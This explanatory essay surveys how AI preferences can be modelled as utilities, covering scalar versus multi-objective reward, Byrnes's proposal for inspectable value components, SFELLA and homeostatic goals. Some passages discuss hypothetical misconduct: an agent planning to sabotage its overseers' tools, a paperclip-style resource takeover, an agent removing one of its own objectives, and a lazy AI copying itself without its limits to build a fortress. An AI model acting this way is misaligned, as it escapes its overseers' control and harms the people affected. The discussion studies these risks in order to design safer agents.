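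One objection is that the models only repeat opinions from their training data. Mazeika and colleagues accept that overlapping data probably explains why larger models have similar utilities. They reply that the preferences still matter because, unlike a haphazard collection of borrowed opinions, they form a consistent ranking that also predicts answers to open-ended questions.

Forcing a choice may also exaggerate preferences. A model with no preference between two countries still has to pick one, and any consistent habit, such as favouring the shorter description, would look like a value. Presenting the options in both orders doesn't remove such habits. But Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent when a comparison was reworded, which makes some of these habits less likely.

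Yamin and colleagues contrast their method with that of Mazeika and colleagues, who mainly asked models which outcomes they prefer instead of having them choose actions with uncertain results. In the medical tasks, the models' descriptions of their own costs were not a reliable guide to their decisions. The open-ended questions partly address this concern, but the models are still only answering questions when they name a painting to save.

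The wording also mixes beliefs with values. The model is given each option as an observation and has to choose which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. Its answer therefore depends on what it infers from the observation, as desirability does in Jeffrey's theory. If the model drew different conclusions about the wider world from news of ten lives saved in one country than from news of one life saved in another, its choice between them wouldn't reveal a pure exchange rate between lives.

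Two of the tests suggest that the models' ratings take predictions into account. In larger models, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was closer to the average utility of the possible candidates, weighted by their chances, as Jeffrey's formula requires. In another test, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations could each lead to a good or a bad ending. Larger models' ratings of the starting situations more closely matched the endings they were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

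### Looking for separate parts inside the model

As with the monkey choosing between juice and banana, consistent choices don't show that an agent calculates utilities, let alone that it does so in a part separate from the one that predicts outcomes. An agent with a separate predictor and evaluator could also choose inconsistently, because both could be unreliable.

Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to examine the internal activity of some models. A linear probe is a weighted sum of that activity, trained to estimate a quantity, in this case the utility of an outcome. In the larger models, the probes accounted for choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, and the researchers conclude that the models represent utilities internally.

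But the probe may do part of the evaluation itself. A probe trained on the delivery robot that stores (9, 5) could learn the weights 1 and −1 and output 4, a number the robot doesn't store. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it chooses, or that it keeps values separate from predictions.

Changing either the beliefs or the values and watching the other would be better evidence. The devaluation tests on rats did something similar. With a language model, researchers could alter the internal activity that seems to represent an outcome's value, then check whether the model's decisions change as expected while its forecasts stay the same. Yamin and colleagues' prompts are a rough version of this test, but a prompt can affect every part of the model at once.

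## What several dimensions add to a single number

Mazeika and colleagues fitted one utility to each outcome, from a pet parrot to a change in property law. The delivery robot's owner could likewise give every possible shift a single number instead of counting deliveries and damage separately. This may lose something if one number per shift can't represent the owner's preferences, or if the owner needs more than a ranking.

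### The case for one number

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that one utility function is enough for anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set them out roughly as follows:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
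- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Continuity lets us give each shift a utility. Suppose the best possible shift, with 9 deliveries and no damage, has a utility of 1, and the worst, with no deliveries and 5 damaged items, has a utility of 0. If the owner thinks a shift with 8 deliveries and 1 damaged item is exactly as good as an 85% chance of the best shift and a 15% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.85. The other conditions ensure that ranking all lotteries by their average utility matches the owner's own ranking.

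The proof doesn't depend on what an outcome contains. An outcome could have two attributes or two hundred, and they could interact in any way, as the two loads for the exhibit do. So caring about many things doesn't show that people need more than one utility. An agent also has to pick one option, and a single number makes that easy.

### The dispute over scalar reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the bolder claim that maximising one reward number could produce intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, plan where to store them, remember the place and mislead other squirrels about it. Go researchers used to treat openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and had trouble combining the results. AlphaZero's only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned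 all these skills together.

Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may have several objectives, but reply that one reward can represent a weighted combination of them, as well as different attitudes to risk and delay. They also distinguish their claim about intelligence from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising expected total reward. A goal that no reward can express would refute the reward hypothesis but not their claim, which requires only that some rewards lead to intelligent behaviour.

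In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They doubt that it could account for the full range of human language and social behaviour, where aims conflict. For example, a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. But an agent with one long-run reward would also protect that trust if losing it reduced its future reward enough.

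Their biological argument has a similar weakness. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. Some drives work on different timescales, since pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait. This is good evidence that several internal rewards are useful, but it also shows that a process with one objective can create them. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent might develop its own internal rewards in this way, but they think it is better design to build in the objectives designers already know about than to wait for the agent to find them.

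Vamplew and colleagues also object to the rewards that Silver and colleagues imagine. An agent that earns 1 for every round pebble might learn about tides, invent tools, persuade people to help and set up a pebble-collecting corporation. They compare it to the thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. The danger comes from what the reward leaves out. An agent with separate rewards for pebbles and shells would be just as dangerous, while an agent with a single reward that included human welfare might be less dangerous.

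### Goals that a reward cannot express

Even if a person has one utility for every complete outcome, a designer may not be able to turn it into a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues note that paying the agent for each change in utility, as Kim and colleagues did, always works but may require a record of everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward depends only on the latest observation and action. They prove that one exists only if the person's preferences also meet a fifth condition. For any event t, and any two histories A and B that could follow it,

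U(t, then A) − U(t, then B) = γ(t) × [U(A) − U(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. An event can therefore shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't enlarge or reverse it.

The exhibit's owner violates this condition. Let t be the arrival of the north load, A the arrival of the south load, and B nothing further. After t, the south load raises the utility from 0.3 to 1, a gain of 0.7. Without t, it raises the utility from 0 to 0.3. For the condition to hold, γ(t) would have to be 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. With γ(t) = 1, the condition would imply that the owner is indifferent between the two lift plans.

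An augmented state that records what has already arrived solves this. A vector reward would let the designer apply the owner's rule without changing the observations, but the robot would still need that record to act well.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) treats goals as requirements on the agent's behaviour, and shows that no Markov reward can express some of them. Suppose the owner wants the robot to use the same lift in the morning and the afternoon, but doesn't mind which of the two lifts it uses. Each combination of lift and time of day has its own reward. Together, the two acceptable plans use each of the four combinations once, and so do the two unacceptable plans. The two pairs therefore have the same total reward, so the acceptable plans can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. The paper gives efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists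 and construct one if it does.

More memory doesn't help with a rule that applies to averages over many episodes. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) discusses several such rules, including max-min, which judges a policy by its lowest average total. As with other SER rules, mixing policies can help. Totals of (9, 1) and (1, 9) score 1 each, but a coin toss between them scores 5. This breaks the independence condition, because the expected utility of a coin toss can never be higher than the utility of both its results. No reward can express this goal if each episode counts as a separate outcome, but an ordinary utility function over yearly totals can if the owner treats a whole year of episodes as one outcome.

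A designer can also use a soft max-min score, which is an average that gives more weight to lower totals. A number α sets how much more. For (9, 1), the score is 5 when α is 0 and about 1 when α is 1.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites a 2022 proof that vector Markov rewards can express strictly more goals than scalar ones. The paper recommends checking whether the five conditions suit the goal, but not giving up reward.

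### Absolute priority

Some people say that safety comes first and everything else second. Preferences of this kind are called lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a single number can't represent such preferences.

Suppose the owner ranks plans by the risk of injuring someone and uses deliveries only to break ties. A shift with no deliveries and no injuries then ranks below nine safe deliveries and above an injury. The continuity condition requires some gamble between the nine safe deliveries and the injury to be exactly as good as the shift with no deliveries. No such gamble exists, because the owner prefers the shift with no deliveries to any gamble that risks an injury, and a gamble with no such risk is just the nine safe deliveries, which the owner likes better.

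A very large penalty for injuries can only approximate the owner's ranking, which puts avoiding injury ahead of any number of deliveries. If an injury counts as much as losing a million deliveries, the robot will still accept a one-in-two-million risk of injury for one extra delivery. An agent that predicts injuries and deliveries separately can apply the ranking exactly.

But the owner might regret asking for this, because every trip through the lobby carries some risk, so the robot would stay parked. If all its plans involved moving, tiny errors in its injury forecasts would decide between them, and the number of deliveries would almost never affect the choice. Designers therefore often use a threshold. For example, the robot might treat all risks below one in a million as equal, then choose the plan with the most deliveries from those below the threshold. This is more practical, but it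 treats a risk just below the threshold as if it were zero.

### Preferences with gaps

The completeness condition is also open to doubt. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally happy with an apple or a banana from having no preference at all, as someone might have none between justice and mercy. Abel and colleagues give the example of breakfast and a walk on the beach, which may have no common measure.

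A small improvement to one option can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or unable to rank them. Suppose the robot's owner is sure that a damaged item is as bad as losing between one and two deliveries, but has no view on where in that range. Policy P, with 9 deliveries and 5 damaged items, is then worth between −1 and 4 deliveries. Policy Q, with 3 deliveries and no damage, is worth 3, so the owner can't rank P and Q. If P made one more delivery, it would be worth between 0 and 5, and the owner still couldn't rank them, whereas an owner who had been indifferent would now prefer P.

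One utility function can't represent this gap, but a robot that stores (9, 5) and (3, 0) can detect it by checking whether one policy is better under every weight the owner allows. It can also tell that policy R, with 8 deliveries and 1 damaged item, is worth between 6 and 7 and so beats both. If R isn't available, the robot still has to do something, such as ask the owner or follow an agreed default.

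### Weights that are unknown or may change

When the weights are fixed and known, a robot that stores the vector (9, 5) makes the same choices as one that stores 4. Storing the vector may make learning faster or slower, but it doesn't add anything to the robot's goal. When the weights change, the robot with the vector can revalue its stored policies immediately, though the best policy for the new weights may not be among them.

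Keeping the dimensions separate also helps, less obviously, when the weights are unknown. Suppose a damaged item is equally likely to count as one lost delivery or two. P is then worth 4 or −1, for an average of 1.5, so the robot should choose Q, which is worth 3. It needs only the two averages to decide this. But if it can first ask the owner which weight is right, it will choose P when P is worth 4 and Q otherwise. This raises its average to 3.5, so asking is worth half a delivery. A robot that stored only the averages couldn't calculate the benefit of asking or use the owner's answer.

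Vamplew and colleagues recommend that agents learn policies for many possible weightings of their objectives while pursuing their current goal. People would then choose among these policies, review what happened and adjust the weights, the forecasts or the list of objectives. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. If the control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, it should ask someone or shut down safely. If there isn't time, it should act and report the decision for review.

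*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* makes a related case for vector rewards, citing evidence that designers often specify rewards wrongly. Separate objectives make it easier to correct a mistake in one without changing the others.

### Inspecting the reasons for a choice

People may also need to know why an agent made a choice. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (2021) describes a household robot that breaks a vase. If the robot stores only one value for each action, it can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. Predicting each objective separately lets it report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the risk of hitting the family dog by 0.5 percentage points.

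The owner can then correct the forecast if the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, or the weights if the forecast was right but the owner would have accepted the risk. This works only if each forecast is accurate by itself, which training on the total doesn't ensure.

### Byrnes's proposal

Steven Byrnes's *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* applies this idea to future AI systems with general intelligence. As in value decomposition, the agent learns a separate value for each component of its reward and adds these values to compare plans. The part of the agent that learns which plans to propose still trains on the total.

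At first, this agent behaves exactly like one with a single value. Byrnes has two reasons for building it anyway, one of which is that it would be easier to inspect. If an agent gives a high value to some plan for changing its own thinking, a single number doesn't show whether the plan is useful or an attempt to sabotage its overseers' tools. Separate values would show which rewards the agent expects from the plan, such as the reward for following yesterday's command or last week's. They wouldn't show how the plan would earn those rewards, and Byrnes doesn't regard them as a complete solution.

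The second reason is that designers can change the agent's behavior immediately. Byrnes imagines an alien removing someone's desire for the respect of people they admire. After a few evenings of telling jokes, hearing laughter and feeling nothing, the person might stop joking. Much later, they might stop watching football, which they had taken up to fit in. A program that learns one value also adjusts slowly, because each correction has to spread from the reward back to the earlier steps that led to it. Designers who changed the reward for safety reasons wouldn't want to wait. With separate values, they can give the unwanted component a weight of 0, and the agent will leave it out of its next comparison.

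However, if the delivery robot used to wait in the lobby because it earned a reward for greeting visitors, waiting there will still be the first action it considers after its owner removes that reward. Byrnes acknowledges that an agent will keep proposing actions out of old habit and may sometimes take them without thinking. Byrnes thinks this probably doesn't matter much for safety, because dangerous new plans would take deliberate thought, and the agent would check their value. But the network that Herd and colleagues built often accepted its first plan out of habit, which is a reason for caution.

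Separate proposers for each component would reduce this problem, but Byrnes estimates that they would multiply the computation needed, while separate values would add only a few percent. A commenter suggested that an agent with a world model wouldn't need separate values, since it could foresee that an outcome no longer brings reward. Byrnes partly disagreed, because "model-based" covers many designs, some of which also store values.

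### Whether this is single-objective learning

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that several objectives can keep one another in check. An agent that pursued only human happiness might keep people in a comfortable cage, but an objective for human autonomy would count against that plan.

Byrnes asked in a comment whether the method was just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. If V is the list of values and S is the function that combines them, the agent maximises a single number, S(V). Byrnes's reasons for keeping the list were that people can inspect V and change S while the agent is running. Ben Smith accepted this description of the method but thought the label was a matter of wording, and preferred not to call it single-objective because the agent combines its objectives when it chooses an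 action, not while it learns.

Byrnes is right about any single choice with a fixed S. The happiness example doesn't require a vector either, because a single utility could include both happiness and autonomy. But if S isn't a weighted sum, the agent's policy can depend on whether it applies S to each reward or to predicted totals, as with the criteria for trade-offs over time.

### Soft maximin

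Smith's team tested several functions for S. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, wanted an agent that would avoid serious harm to any objective without ignoring the others. Their main proposal, called SFELLA, transforms the predicted total x for each objective before adding the results up:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

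A gain of 3 adds about 1.4 to the score, and a loss of 3 subtracts about 19. An action that does both is therefore much worse than doing nothing, which scores 0.

The paper compares SFELLA with three other functions and an existing threshold rule, which first secures an acceptable level of safety and then maximises performance. ELA uses 1 − exp(−x) for all values of x, so gains above about 3 add almost nothing. LELA adds x to that formula, so gains always count. SEBA leaves performance unchanged and squares the safety penalty.

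The agents learned four small tasks, with one reward for performance and another for safety. In two of them, the agent carries bottles along a corridor. Whenever it holds two, it has a 10% chance on each square of dropping one. In one version the dropped bottle breaks, and in the other the agent can pick it up again. In the third, the agent can reach its goal in six moves by going through two doors, in eight if it also closes them behind it, or in ten by going around. In the fourth, Sokoban, it has to push a box aside, and the quick route leaves the box stuck in a corner.

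The table gives the average score over 5,000 rounds of learning. The score combines performance with a heavy penalty for harm.

| Rule | Breakable bottles | Unbreakable bottles | Doors | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 2.55 | 26.40 | 4.51 | 10.91 |
| SFELLA | 5.57 | 27.44 | 4.31 | 11.06 |
| ELA | 4.61 | 18.07 | 3.20 | 10.55 |
| LELA | 0.56 | 29.55 | 8.63 | −14.97 |
| SEBA | 0.94 | 28.94 | −0.56 | −15.35 |

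SFELLA's clearest advantage over the threshold rule was with breakable bottles. It made fewer mistakes while learning, which would matter for a robot that has to learn among real bottles. After learning, the two performed almost equally well.

The final score was a weighted combination of performance and safety, so the experiment shows how well each rule met a goal that can be expressed as one number. It doesn't show that people's values have the shape of SFELLA. Because it used only two objectives and small tasks, it also provides little evidence about agents that have to balance dozens of objectives.

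SFELLA may also give too little weight to rare disasters, because Smith and colleagues applied it to predicted averages. A 1% chance of losing 10 is an average loss of 0.1, which SFELLA scores at about −0.1. If the agent instead applied the function to each possible outcome and then averaged the results, the same risk would score about −220, but the agent would have to predict the distribution of outcomes.

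### The scale of each attribute

Smith and colleagues repeated the tests after multiplying one of the two rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. SFELLA scored higher than the threshold rule in 23 of the 36 combinations of task and scale (counting the original scales), often by a small margin. SFELLA still performed well when the performance rewards were larger. When they were multiplied by 100, it scored 5.38 with breakable bottles, while ELA fell to −16.27.

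Multiplying the safety rewards by 100 lowered SFELLA's score to −4.33 with breakable bottles and to 2.97 in Sokoban, where the threshold rule still scored 10.67.

A change of units can have the same effect. Suppose a plan gains 9 on deliveries and loses 2 on damage. SFELLA scores it at 2.3 − 6.4, or about −4.1, and the robot stays parked. If the designer measures damage in boxes of ten items, the loss becomes 0.2, the score becomes about 2.1, and the robot goes ahead. The designer can correct for this with a scaling factor, but has to choose it. In a weighted sum, the factor sets only the exchange rate between attributes, while in SFELLA it also sets the point at which losses become intolerable.

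Smith and colleagues call this calibration problem unsolved. They add that more objectives can make an agent's behaviour harder to predict, because the objectives can combine in many more ways. An agent whose objectives conflict might also have a reason to remove one of them.

### When one attribute blocks every action

A rule that protects every objective can prevent an agent from doing anything. Suppose each action has an independent 10% chance of harming any given objective. Then 81% of actions harm neither of two objectives, but only about 12% harm none of 20. If the agent judges each action by its worst effect, and doing nothing always scores 0, it will usually do nothing.

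Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis and suggest using it as a signal to ask a person. The agent should ask if the non-linear rule rejects an action that a plain sum would choose and the agent has no other usable plan. If both rules favour doing nothing, it doesn't need to ask. This is sensible when people are available and the agent can safely wait, but a self-driving car on a motorway can't stop and ask whenever its objectives conflict.

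### Goals with a best level

Many biological needs have a best level, and too much is as bad as too little. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should have goals of this kind, called homeostatic goals. A simple version gives each attribute x a target t and a weight w:

U = −[w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + …]

If the targets for food and water are both 1 and the weights are equal, one unit of each scores 0. Two units of food and no water score −2, although the total amount is the same. One unit of food and no water scores −1, so the second unit of food lowers the score.

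An agent with such goals could stop once it had made the 100 paperclips its owner wanted. Its goals would penalize large deviations more than small ones, so it would attend to whichever need was furthest from its target. Pihlakas also expects the agent to accept correction more readily, because its design would assume that targets may change.

These benefits come from the shape of the utility function. The formula gives one number, an ordinary additive utility with a curved function for each attribute. As with other curved utilities, averages aren't enough if the levels are uncertain. Here the agent also needs to know how much each level varies.

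Homeostatic goals can also block one another. Suppose the owner's target for noise is 0, but a pump keeps the level near 10. Reducing the noise from 10 to 9 improves the score by 19, while making a missing delivery improves it by 1. The robot may spend the whole day trying to quiet the pump. Pihlakas accepts that an agent sometimes has to abandon a target it can't reach. An agent also needs some freedom to neglect one goal for a while, or it might waste its time running back and forth between food and water.

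In 2025, Pihlakas and colleagues tested language models on simple tasks with targets to maintain or several objectives to balance. The models often did well for many steps, then began to maximise one quantity without limit and usually didn't recover, though in some trials they succeeded until the end. Stating a target in the instructions therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to it.

A commenter on the essay raised a harder problem. Suppose a lazy AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It won't bother to build a fortress around the bin, but it might copy itself, remove the laziness from the copy and let the copy build the fortress. Having other goals might not prevent this, since the AI could pursue them while the copy worked. Pihlakas replied that the copy would have drawbacks, that the original agent would be responsible for it, and that a well-designed copy would respect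 all of the original's goals. This reply works if the original cares about everything the fortress would damage. If it doesn't, the target of 100 doesn't limit how much effort the agent will put into making sure the bin holds 100 paperclips.
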